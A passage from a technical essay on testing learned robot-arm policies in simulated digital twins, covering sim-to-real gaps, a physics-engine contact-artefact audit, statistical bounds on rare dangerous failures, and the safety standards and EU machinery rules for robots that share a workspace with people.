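is positive. Here $r_{\text{hole}}$ and $r_{\text{tube}}$ are the radii of the hole and the tube, and $e$ is how far off-centre the tube arrives. If the hole's radius is only 0.5 mm larger than the tube's, misplacing the rack by 1 mm in the twin can turn a success into a failure.

Several twins can match the same recordings. If a part slid during a recorded lift, the part may have been oilier or the grip weaker than expected. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep several candidate twins, each weighted by how well it fits the evidence, and run the skill in all of them. If the skill succeeds in some candidates and fails in others, the system chooses the next measurement by weighing how much it should reduce the risk of a wrong decision against the resources it requires.

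They trained policies on demonstrations from their twins and compared them with policies trained on equal amounts of real data. Across 1,320 real trials of 11 skills, the twin-trained policies reached 87% to 92% of the average success rate of those trained on real data. Twins do not always substitute for real experience this well. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their policies on real runs and human demonstrations, average success on the real robots rose from 23.8% to 77.5%.

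### Where twins go wrong

Contact is the hardest thing on the bench to simulate. Friction changes with oil and dust, and a rubber finger pad bends around the edge of a part, so it resists twisting differently from the rigid finger that many simulators assume. A soft object, such as a cleaning rag left in the tray, is even harder to simulate because its shape changes whenever something touches it.

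Simulated camera images also differ from real ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* reports adjusting the simulated lighting until the policy performed as well as possible. A bench developer who did the same could remove from the simulation the glare that causes failures on the real bench.

Timing errors arise because a real camera image takes time to reach the policy and a real motor takes time to respond. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared a small self-driving car with its simulated version and found that the real car tended to stray further from its path. The likely causes it gives include mechanical delay, friction and changing light. Wear adds error more slowly, since a twin fitted when the finger pads were new becomes less accurate as they wear down.

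Human behaviour may be the least predictable part. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) compared 100 real handovers from a robot to a person with 500 simulated ones. The robot failed to sense the person's pull in 7.1% of the valid real handovers and 6.5% of the simulated ones, but the researchers had already tuned the simulation, so this agreement does not show that it would have predicted the rate in advance. In the real handovers, the robot missed only pulls that were gentler than usual. A simulated worker pulls that gently only if someone has programmed it to. Putting real people into a virtual scene helps only partly. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that they may not behave there as they would in a real workplace.

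### When the simulator causes the failure

A simulator can also produce motion that no real object would make. The October 2026 audit by Zhou and colleagues describes a run in which LingBot-VA put a can in a basket and let go. In one 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out, and RoboTwin recorded a failure.

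The cause was a false contact. PhysX, the physics engine, reported that the can and the basket's thin wall overlapped, typically by about 21.5 mm. In the 35 runs that Zhou and colleagues traced, the two were actually about 15 mm apart. The version of PhysX in RoboTwin uses a fixed threshold that makes its distance calculation fail for very small pieces of a wall. The engine then removes the supposed overlap in a single 4-millisecond step, which for 21.5 mm requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second.

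Their tool, SimuGuard, checks every physics step for these events. It flags an object that suddenly speeds up just after touching something, unless gravity or a push from the robot could explain the speed. To test whether the event determined the result, they replayed the robot's recorded commands but limited how fast the engine could push the object away. The limit began 0.1 seconds before the false contact, and everything before that matched the original run. As a control, they applied the same limit to 133 runs without such an event, and no result changed.

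The problem was concentrated in five tasks that involve thin-walled containers. LingBot-VA failed 44 times on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained a contact artefact (a sudden motion that the engine produced). On replay, 21 of the 40 became successes. The artefacts also produced false successes, because a can thrown out of the basket sometimes lands back in it. Nineteen successful runs contained an artefact, and 10 of them failed on replay. After replay, the success rate on the five tasks rose from 83.1% to 87.3%.

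Replaying old commands cannot show what the policy would have done next, so Zhou and colleagues also repaired the engine and ran new trials. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 trials, compared with 89 in the original engine, and no artefacts occurred. On 39 other tasks, the repair made almost no difference (719 successes out of 780, compared with 721).

Artefacts were rarer on LIBERO and RoboCasa, which use MuJoCo, with 7 in 700 runs. The detector needs human supervision, because on two other benchmarks fewer than a third of the flagged events that people checked were real artefacts. The bench developer should still watch recordings of failed trials and some successful ones before trusting the count. An artefact that throws a part could look like a dangerous failure of the skill, and the developer might then spend weeks fixing a policy that did not cause it.

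### A score of 97.65% in one simulator and zero in another

*ROBOGATE* reports a much larger disagreement for GR00T N1.6, a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. After being trained for the study on a set of LIBERO tasks, the model succeeded in 97.65% of LIBERO trials, which run in MuJoCo, but in none of *ROBOGATE*'s 68 scenarios, which run in Isaac Sim. The paper attributes the gap to differences in images, physics, objects and scenes.

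All 68 failures were missed grasps, in which the gripper closed without touching the object, so the physics of gripping cannot explain them. Either the model must have located the object incorrectly, or the arm must not have moved to the position the model specified. A mismatch in the interface between the model and the simulator could cause either error.

Several details suggest this. The model takes images from a front camera and a wrist camera, but the paper describes only one screen-capture camera for the Isaac Sim tests. The test program also multiplies the model's position commands by 2 cm and its rotation commands by 0.05 radians. If LIBERO's training data used a larger scale, the arm would stop short and close its gripper in empty air. The paper mentions a scaling error as a possible problem with another model, the one with 66 collisions.

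All seven learned models also scored zero, even with ordinary objects, ordinary lighting and central placement. The paper rules out a fault in the test program because a scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenarios. But the script does not rely on a model to interpret camera images or on the conversion of that model's outputs, so its success is weak evidence that those parts work. The timing is also odd, because the paper gives a limit of 15 seconds per trial but an average of 64.3 seconds for the untuned version of GR00T.

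Learned policies can succeed in Isaac Sim. In the audit, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 28.1% of 2,400 trials on RoboLab, which also runs in Isaac Sim, and a later version of GR00T in 8.8%. These results make an interface fault in *ROBOGATE* more plausible, but they do not prove one because those versions had different training.

The tester could settle the matter by sending the recorded commands from a successful LIBERO run through *ROBOGATE*'s converter to see whether the arm follows the same path, then rebuilding one LIBERO scene in Isaac Sim with both cameras. Until someone does this, the result shows only that a high score in one test setup may not carry over to another. It cannot measure the gap between simulation and reality, because *ROBOGATE* includes no trials on a real robot.

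### Ranking policies correctly

A developer might use a simulator to choose the better of two policies, to predict how often the chosen one will succeed, or to predict how often it will do something dangerous. A simulator that works well for comparing policies may still predict both of these rates incorrectly.

There is fairly good evidence that simulation can rank policies by their real performance. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaced the physical scene with a neural network that predicts what the robot's camera will see. Its scores for eight policies had a rank correlation of 0.970 with a leaderboard of real results, where 1 would mean an identical order. Zhou and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.81 between simulated and real success for eight models on *RoboDojo*, which uses the same policy interface for simulated and real tests.

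*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) gives a less favourable picture. It compared three simulated benchmarks with a real robot, using five policies, nine tasks, 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones. The researchers varied the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of instructions and the objects, and calculated a rank correlation for each:

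| Simulated benchmark | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Not tested | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real-robot results when the wording changed, but did no better than chance when the appearance changed. A developer therefore needs to know whether a simulator is reliable for the change being tested. Training the policies briefly on data from REALM raised REALM's average correlation with real-robot results to 0.875.

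These correlations are uncertain. Five policies ranked at random would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Each policy also had only about 45 real trials for each kind of change, so its real success rate is uncertain by up to 15 percentage points either way. Some of the simulation's apparent ranking errors may therefore come from errors in the real ranking.

### Predicting the average

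Success rates in simulation and reality can be highly correlated even when their averages differ. If every policy succeeded exactly half as often in simulation as in reality, the correlation would be perfect, but every predicted average would be wrong.

*DREAM* (2026) reconstructed a real scene in simulation and ranked three policies correctly on both of its tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. However, simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in all but one case. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, which used 20 matched starting positions for each of four tasks, policies instead scored slightly higher in simulation than on the real robot.

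Some simulators match reality more closely. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks, with simulated and real success rates close to equal. Even with such a simulator, the bench developer would need to run some real lifts before assuming that a 96% simulated pass rate means 96% in reality.

### Predicting rare dangerous failures

Whether simulated violation rates track real ones matters most to the safety officer, but the evidence on this is the weakest. *MANIGUARD* found that they did not. It covered only three policies, but studies of mobile robots and cars suggest the same conclusion.

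*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) searched for disturbances that would make a robot leave its permitted area. Simulation predicted about 67% of the disturbances that made the physical robot fail. Another 28 disturbances looked harmless in simulation but caused failures on the physical robot.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) repeated simulated scenarios on a test track. Two scenarios that had failed in simulation led to unsafe behaviour in five of eight track runs, including one collision. Simulation was thus good at identifying potentially dangerous scenarios, but less reliable at identifying safe ones. In a scenario classed as safe in simulation, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian on the track, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

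A few real trials can make failure predictions from simulation much more accurate. In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024), a predictor based only on simulation found failures with 11% accuracy in one example and 36% in another. Adding limited data from the real system raised these figures to 89% and 100%.

Correlations can also leave out the worst cases. *RoboBuilder* (2026) had AI agents design robots to cross a test course. For the 48 designs that crossed it both in simulation and in reality, simulated and real crossing times had a rank correlation of 0.78. That figure excludes every design that crossed in simulation but failed on the real course, which is the kind of error that is most important for a safety test to find.

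### Correcting a simulated average with real trials

If a simulator's average is off by a consistent amount, a developer can measure the error and subtract it. SureSim, the method from *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, does this with paired trials, which run the same task on the real robot and in simulation from matching conditions.

Let $Y$ be the real score and $f$ the simulated score for the same conditions. Since $Y = f + (Y-f)$, the same is true of their averages:

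$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = \mathbb{E}[f] + \mathbb{E}[Y-f].$$

The developer can estimate $\mathbb{E}[f]$ from many cheap simulations and the average error, $\mathbb{E}[Y-f]$, from a few paired trials. With $n$ paired trials and $N$ additional simulations, SureSim's estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i).$$

Suppose the bench skill passes 96% of 10,000 simulated lifts. The developer repeats 100 of them, chosen at random, on the real arm. The simulated arm passes 95 of those 100 and the real arm passes 89, so the developer subtracts 6 percentage points from 96% and estimates the real arm's success rate at 90%.

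The correction removes the simulator's bias but adds uncertainty of its own. If $N$ is much larger than $n$, the variance of the estimate is roughly

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}.$$

Running more simulations reduces only the $\operatorname{Var}(f)/N$ term. Real trials alone would give a variance of $\operatorname{Var}(Y)/n$, so simulation helps only if the errors $Y-f$ vary less than the real scores $Y$. If real and simulated scores have equal variance, the correlation between paired results must be above 0.5.

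The researchers tested the method on a Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored each run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. To reduce the effect of chance, they matched every real starting position with 20 simulated ones within a 2 cm square and averaged the results.

One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and it was tested on other objects. Its real and simulated scores on the same objects had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 objects tested both ways and 700 more in simulation only, SureSim's 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. SureSim used over 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone would have needed for an interval that narrow. It still needed 300 real runs, five for each of the 60 objects.

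For $\pi_0$, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. When the researchers removed the hardest of the four starting positions, the policy did well with most objects, and simulation could not predict the small differences that remained. The correlation fell to about −0.05, and SureSim's interval was no narrower than the one from real trials alone.

This could easily happen on the bench, because if nearly every real lift passes, the simulator has little variation to predict. SureSim estimates an average, and even its better interval was 16 percentage points wide. Its estimate can help the production manager predict daily output, but it cannot show that dangerous motion happens less than once in 10,000 lifts.

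### Butler and Finelli's argument

Engineers faced this problem long before learned robot policies existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered systems such as aircraft controls, which might be allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testers would have to run one copy for over a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to expect a single failure.

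They also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug found in testing and extrapolate the improving failure rate. For one program, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The second is to run three separately written versions and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But an experiment with 27 versions of a program found far more shared failures than independence predicted, and confirming independence at such low rates would again take impossibly long.

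Simulation seems to offer a way around the long testing time, because a developer can run simulated trials much faster than a real robot could perform them. Butler and Finelli accept that accelerated testing could work for a system that receives inputs rarely and can process them quickly. If the system receives one input a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, their estimate of about a million years of testing falls to 1.32 years.

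A simulated robot skill comes close to this exception. *ROBOGATE* ran 30,000 trials in under 14 hours on a single graphics card. At that speed, 100 cards could run three million trials in 14 hours. If none failed, the rule of three would put the simulated failure rate below one in a million.

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, says that accurate simulation has long been possible for flight-critical aircraft electronics and in the nuclear industry. A reactor's protection software receives a defined set of readings, which a test can reproduce, but the bench twin has to calculate how an oily part twists between two rubber pads, what the camera then sees, and where a worker reaches.

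Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that test inputs follow the same distribution as inputs in use and that testers detect every failure. They describe software whose developer believed it did not depend on GPS. When assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. A million simulated runs would not have revealed this dependence if the simulator had not modeled GPS.

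### The failures that simulation passes

A simple inequality shows how far the reply can go. Let $R$ mean that the real robot fails and $S$ that the simulated robot fails under matching conditions. Every real failure is either one that the simulator also produces or one that it misses, so

$$P(R) = P(R \text{ and } S) + P(R \text{ and not } S).$$

Failures that happen in both cannot be more common than all simulated failures. Therefore

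$$P(R) \le P(S) + P(R \text{ and not } S).$$

The real failure rate is at most the simulated failure rate plus the miss rate, which is the share of trials in which the real robot fails and the simulated one passes. Three million simulated trials without a failure can show that the simulated failure rate is negligible, but measuring the miss rate requires paired trials, which run the same case in simulation and on the real robot.

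If the developer runs 300 paired trials, drawn at random from real operating conditions, and finds no miss, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the miss rate. The bound on the real failure rate is then also about 1%, or ten failures in a day of 1,000 lifts. Running three billion simulated trials instead of three million would not change that bound. To bring the miss rate below one in a million, the developer would need about three million paired trials without a miss. At 1,000 lifts a day, that would again take more than eight years, and Butler and Finelli said nobody could complete that kind of test.

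If all 300 real lifts pass, the simulations add nothing, because the real trials alone give the same bound of about 1%. Simulation tightens the bound when some real lifts fail and the simulator also fails in those cases. For example, if 12 of the 300 real lifts fail, the real results alone put the failure rate below 6.4%. If the twin also fails in all 12 cases, and many more simulations show that its overall failure rate is 4%, the inequality gives a bound of about 5%.

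The inequality is less useful when the outcome depends on chance. About 7% of LingBot-VA's verdicts on RoboTwin changed when the same seeds ran again, and real lifts vary too. Even a twin with exactly the right failure rate could succeed on many of the lifts that fail in reality, because the same starting state can lead to success or failure. The miss rate would then be almost as high as the real failure rate.

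Rare conditions also receive little testing. If 2% of real lifts slip, 300 random pairs will contain about six slips. The developer could pass this test with a poor simulation of slipping, even though slips caused every dangerous motion in the bench trials.

### Ways to tighten the limit

Choosing real trials where the twin is most likely to be wrong helps find failures that it missed. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) used simulated results to choose a few tests on the target system, and found cases in which only the target failed. *Mind the Gap!* suggests starting with simulated successes in which the driving model was most uncertain. To turn the results of such trials into a failure rate, the developer must still weight them by how often each condition occurs.

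The developer also learns more from paired trials by comparing measurements as well as verdicts. Two lifts can both pass even though the real arm comes 10 cm closer to the forbidden zone than the simulated one. This would not count as a miss, but it shows that the twin can be wrong by 10 cm, so the developer should distrust any simulated trial with a smaller margin. The difference between 5.85 and 1.94 metres on the test track calls for the same caution.

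Testing components separately can lower the bound if harm requires two things to go wrong. Suppose paired trials show that the skill moves dangerously in less than 1% of lifts, and a separate stop is supposed to halt the arm when it does. With nobody nearby, the developer provokes 300 realistic dangerous motions, and the stop works every time. Its failure rate in those situations is then below about 1%. The chance of an unstopped dangerous motion is at most

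$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001,$$

or one in 10,000 lifts, with up to a 10% chance that one of the two bounds is wrong. This calculation does not assume that the policy and the stop fail independently, because the developer tested the stop during dangerous motions. It does assume that the provoked motions resemble the ones that would happen in use. Testing the stop only on calm, ordinary movements would bring back the independence assumption that Butler and Finelli criticise.

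Using several plausible twins can also reduce misses. The developer could vary the friction, camera delay and finger-pad softness across twins, then count a lift as a simulated failure if it fails in any of them. This raises $P(S)$, because more lifts fail in at least one twin, but it should lower the miss rate. *SimFusion* (2026) combines a driving simulator that needs less compute with a more detailed one. It similarly uses the detailed one wherever the two are likely to disagree, because relying on the simpler one there could hide real failures.

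However, agreement among twins is weak evidence if they share the same mistake. Twenty twins built on the faulty version of PhysX could all eject the same can, and all would lack a mirror that nobody had modelled. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review, found no proof that agreement between simulators implies agreement with physical outcomes. The paired trials must therefore use the whole set of twins, and 300 pairs without a miss would still leave an upper bound of about 1% on the miss rate.

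Field records can provide far more real trials. If the bench arm completed about 3,000 lifts over three days behind a fence and sensors recorded no dangerous motion, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous motion would be about 0.1%, ten times lower than after 300 paired trials. A month of lifts with no dangerous motion recorded would lower it to about 0.01%. These bounds hold only if the sensors detect every dangerous motion and the parts, lighting and pace match those in later use. The records would not include how people behave around the arm, because the fence keeps them out.

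Littlewood argues that even a bug fix may introduce a new fault, so the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free operation since the repair. If the developer updates the bench policy every month, the failure-free record may never exceed about 30,000 lifts, however long the robot has been working.

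## What approval for a shared workspace requires beyond a pass rate

If every update restarts the failure-free count, a developer who updates the policy each month will never reach a count high enough to prove much about it. Machine-safety engineers mostly avoid this problem by not relying on the policy for safety. They assume the arm will eventually move in a way nobody intended, and they add a separate, much simpler part of the machine to keep that motion from injuring anyone.

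### Rating the hazards

Under the European Union's machinery law, the manufacturer must first identify the machine's intended use and predictable misuse, then list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each injury could be, decide which risks need reducing, and reduce them. A company that builds a machine for its own factory counts as the manufacturer, so the bench developer may have to do this work too.

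The hazard list for the bench would include a blow from the arm, a hand trapped between the gripper and the bench top, a part falling on someone's fingers, a cut from a sharp edge, and a restart while a worker is clearing a dropped part. The safety check in the 500 trials covered only dangerous arm motion.

Engineers then commonly ask whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed rarely or often, and whether they could get out of the way. A chart in ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, turns the answers into a required reliability for the protective function, from level a (lowest) to level e:

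| Injury | Exposure | People can usually avoid it | People can hardly avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent | b | c |
| Serious | Rare | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent | d | e |

People work at the bench all day, so they are frequently exposed to the arm. If it can crush a hand before anyone reacts, the stop needs level e. Slowing the arm enough for people to pull away lowers the required level to d, and slowing it further, until a blow could only bruise, lowers it to b.

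The law also requires the manufacturer to remove the hazard by design where possible, then add protective measures against what is left, and only then warn users about the remaining risk. On the bench, that means first having the robot carry parts low over a deep tray, then adding sensors, and putting up a sign last.

The general method for this work comes from ISO 12100, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its 2010 edition is still current. Two drafts of a replacement failed, and voting on a third closed on 15 September 2026, according to Certifico (2026), an Italian compliance publisher. The new machinery law applies from about four months later, on 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). Certifico warns that the 2010 edition does not cover all of the law's requirements and has no official recognition under it. Manufacturers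 can still use the method, but following it will not by itself give them a legal presumption that they comply.

### Stopping, keeping a distance and limiting force

The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts, both reissued in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). Part 1 covers the robot as the supplier delivers it, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, the parts it handles and the task program. The two parts incorporate most of an earlier specification for robots that work beside people. Neither uses the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be collaborative. The same arm might carry a box of tissues or a hot metal bolt, two loads that ISO contrasts, so a safety approval for the arm does not cover the shared workspace.

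People near a robot arm have three main protections. A protective stop halts the arm when a sensor detects a person or a fault. Speed and separation monitoring measures the distance to the nearest person and slows or stops the arm before it can touch them. Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard the arm can hit or press.

The second of these needs a stopping distance. Suppose a person walks towards the arm at speed $v_h$ while the arm moves towards the person at speed $v_r$. The system takes a time $t_r$ to react, and the arm then brakes steadily for a time $t_s$. The arm must start to react while the gap is at least

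$$S = v_h(t_r+t_s) + v_r t_r + \tfrac{1}{2}v_r t_s + C,$$

where $C$ is an allowance for measurement errors and for a hand stretched out ahead of the body. Part 2 has a mandatory annex on this distance, and a real assessment has to follow it, but the simplified version shows what matters.

For the bench, take 1.6 metres per second for the person, a common assumption for walking. Let the reaction time be 0.1 seconds and the allowance 15 cm, and suppose the arm needs 0.3 seconds to brake from 1 metre per second and proportionally less from lower speeds:

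| Arm speed | Person moves | Arm moves before braking | Arm moves while braking | Allowance | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 64 cm | 10 cm | 15 cm | 15 cm | 104 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 40 cm | 5 cm | 4 cm | 15 cm | 64 cm |
| 0.25 m/s | 28 cm | 2.5 cm | 1 cm | 15 cm | 46 cm |

Most of the required separation distance comes from the person's movement. When the arm moves at full speed, each extra tenth of a second of sensor delay adds 26 cm. Someone assembling parts at the bench will have their hands within a metre of the arm for most of the day, so the arm would have to stop or move very slowly.

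Working closer than that means accepting contact and limiting its force. In a simple model, the hand is a small mass behind a spring, and the peak force in a collision is

$$F = v\sqrt{mk}, \qquad m = \frac{m_a m_h}{m_a+m_h}.$$

Here $v$ is the arm's speed, $k$ is the stiffness of the hand, and $m_a$ and $m_h$ are the moving masses of the arm and the hand. With illustrative values of 75,000 newtons per metre for $k$, 6 kg for $m_a$ and 0.6 kg for $m_h$, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second hits a free hand with about 51 newtons. If the hand is trapped against the bench top, it can't move away, so the calculation uses the arm's full 6 kg and the force rises to about 168 newtons. At 1 metre per second, the force is about 202 newtons on a free hand and 671 newtons on a trapped one, not including any force from motors that keep pushing.

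Pressure matters as well as force. A blow of 51 newtons spread over 2 square centimetres of rubber might be harmless, but the same blow through a metal edge of 0.05 square centimetres produces 40 times the pressure. Part 2 therefore has separate annexes on contact limits and on validating force-limited applications. An engineer can measure force and pressure on the real arm, with a force sensor where the hand would be, and the measurement doesn't depend on how often the policy makes a mistake.

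### How reliable the stop must be

A stop that protects people is a safety function, and the letters a to e are its performance levels. Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, a page from a sensor manufacturer, lists the rate of dangerous failures for each level. The last column converts the highest rate allowed at each level into years of continuous running:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them, at least |
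|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 year |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 years |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 38 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 years |

Keyence's table follows the 2006 edition of ISO 13849-1. The revised edition uses the term "average frequency" instead of "probability" for the rate. DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurer, says this change has no technical effect.

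Showing level d with 95% confidence by counting failures would take about three million hours, or 342 years, without a failure, so nobody establishes these rates that way. ISO (2023) instead relates the level to how the circuit is arranged, how long its components last before a dangerous failure, how many faults its self-checks detect, and how well it resists causes that disable several components at once.

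A simplified calculation shows how these combine. Suppose a stop circuit fails dangerously once in 50 years on average, or 2.3 times per million hours, which is only level c. The designer adds a second circuit that can also stop the arm, and a daily check that finds any failed circuit. Independent failures would then disable both circuits on the same day about once in eight billion hours. But if one failure in 20 disables both circuits together, as a power surge might, the rate is about 0.11 per million hours, which is level d, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from these shared failures.

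The calculation works because a stop circuit is simple and its components have known failure rates. A policy with millions of learned weights has neither property. The calculated rate also doesn't account for design mistakes, such as a separation distance that is too short, so engineers have to look for those through review and testing.

### Failures per lift and failures per hour

The bench trials suggested that 0.06% of real lifts would involve dangerous motion. At 1,000 lifts in an eight-hour day, that is 0.075 dangerous lifts an hour, or 75,000 times the highest rate allowed at level d. This does not mean that the skill needs to become 75,000 times better.

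Converting lifts to hours puts the dangerous failure rates of the skill and the stop in the same units, but they still count different events. The skill fails dangerously when it makes a motion that could hurt someone now. The stop fails dangerously when it would not work if triggered, but nobody gets hurt unless the arm also moves dangerously with a person in the way. The skill's rate also comes from counting simulated trials under an assumed slip rate, while the stop's comes from component data.

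The rate of dangerous motions can be combined with the rate at which the stop fails. Suppose the stop halts every dangerous motion while it works, and fails once in a million hours. If nobody notices the failure, the next dangerous motion is unprotected. At 0.6 dangerous motions a day, that motion would come within about two days on average, and at the upper bound of 10.7 a day, within an hour. Both delays are very short compared with a million hours, so an unnoticed stop failure would lead to an unprotected motion about once in a million hours. For one bench running 2,000 hours a year, that is once in 500 years, and for 20 benches, once in 25 years.

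Protection therefore breaks down at almost the same rate even if the skill misbehaves eighteen times as often. The developer no longer has to claim that the 96% pass rate shows people are safe, only that it shows the arm is worth installing. The count of dangerous motions shows how often the stop will have to act. Each interruption costs the production manager money and requires someone to restart the arm, and a stop that interrupts work 11 times a day gives workers a reason to disable it.

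The safety stop must be independent of the skill, so it cannot rely on the policy's camera to detect people. It must also recognise every motion that could cause harm. Even then, it protects people only if the arm is harmless once it has stopped.

### Loads that stay dangerous

A stationary arm holding a hot bolt or a blade can still burn or cut anyone who touches it. Limiting the arm's force does little to prevent cuts from a sharp edge, so the workspace needs a cover, a different gripper or a fence.

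A dropped load is worse, because stopping can cause it. On the bench, a grip of 30 newtons and a friction coefficient of 0.5 can resist a combined force of 15 newtons along the fingers. The weight of a clean 1 kg part uses 9.8 newtons of that, which leaves room for a sideways deceleration of

$$\sqrt{15^2 - 9.8^2} \approx 11.4 \text{ metres per second squared.}$$

An arm that stops from 1 metre per second in 0.3 seconds decelerates at only 3.3 metres per second squared, so it keeps hold of the part. If the developer fits stronger brakes that stop the arm in 0.05 seconds, the separation distance falls from 104 cm to about 52 cm, but the deceleration rises to 20 metres per second squared and the part starts to slide out of the fingers. Stronger brakes therefore make the arm less likely to hit someone but more likely to throw the part at them.

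European law's rule against dropping a held piece sets no acceptable percentage, whereas *ROBOGATE* sets a limit of 3%. The law accepts that the state of the art may prevent a manufacturer from fully meeting every requirement, but the design must then come as close as possible. On the bench, a gripper that closes by spring force when the power fails would help, as would a tray to catch dropped parts. Slip trials show where parts land and therefore how far the tray has to extend.

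### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A bench arm with brakes stays still when its power is cut, but a walking robot can fall over. A 60 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops 80 cm releases about 470 joules, nearly 100 times as much energy as the bench's part falling half a metre. A robot 1.7 metres tall could land on someone 1.7 metres away, so a separation distance based only on its walking speed and braking time would be too short.

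One option is for the robot to lower itself before its power is cut. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an Agility Robotics machine that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling reduces the distance the robot can fall, but it takes time, and the legs, their power supply and the balance software must all keep working while it happens. They therefore become part of the safety function, whose reliability is much harder to calculate than that of a circuit that cuts the power.

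Existing standards do not fully cover balancing robots in industrial settings, although BSI, the British standards body, says these robots are already in use there. According to a BSI project description, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, does not apply to industrial settings. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is planned for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation, several stages before publication. It covers only the robot, and a separate second part is planned on installing the robot in a workplace.

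*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the key standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with standards. Manufacturers are going ahead anyway, and more than 50,000 humanoids will ship in 2026, according to a forecast quoted by Robotics & Automation News.

Xinhua's *Inside a humanoid robot's final exam* (2026) describes a test programme in Tianjin, China, where humanoids go through boxing, balance checks, repeated walking and reliability tests before they start work. Good balance makes a robot less likely to fall on someone. But passing those tests would not show what happens to a person nearby when the robot does fall, or when someone presses its emergency stop in mid-stride.

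Seeded trials could help estimate where a walking robot would fall if it lost power. A tester could cut the simulated robot's power at thousands of random moments in its walk and record where it lands each time. The tester could then cut a real robot's power a few dozen times over padded ground to check whether the simulated landing area was large enough.

### Learned behaviour under the new European law

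What approval requires for a learned policy depends largely on whether the policy performs a safety function. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess any safety component with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. If a learned policy moves the bench arm but a conventional laser scanner and relay stop it, the learned part performs no safety function and this rule should not apply. The rule may well apply to a neural network that recognises people in a camera image and decides when to stop the arm.

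It is unclear which systems the rule applies to, because the law does not define self-evolving behaviour. Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance website, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after installation or also those trained beforehand and then frozen, which are far more common. A narrow reading would exempt a frozen person-detector from compulsory outside assessment, although its mistakes could be just as dangerous as those of a detector that keeps learning.

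The law does not allow a machine to change the settings of its own safety functions, even while it is learning, if this could create a hazard. It also requires that the control system of a self-evolving machine keep it within its defined task and space, that a person be able to correct the machine at any time, and that errors in the control logic not lead to hazardous situations. A policy that makes dangerous motions in 3% of slips would be unlikely to meet that last requirement by itself, but a machine that runs the policy and reliably stops those motions might.

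An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines out of the EU's general AI law. According to EUROGIP, the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them to the machinery rules.

### Where seeded trials fit in a safety case

All this evidence has to add up to one decision. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It breaks the overall claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for someone to check. A safety case for the bench might contain these:

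| Claim | Main evidence | What seeded trials add |
|---|---|---|
| The arm cannot hit or trap a hand hard enough to injure it | Speed limit, and forces measured on the real arm | Arm positions in which to measure |
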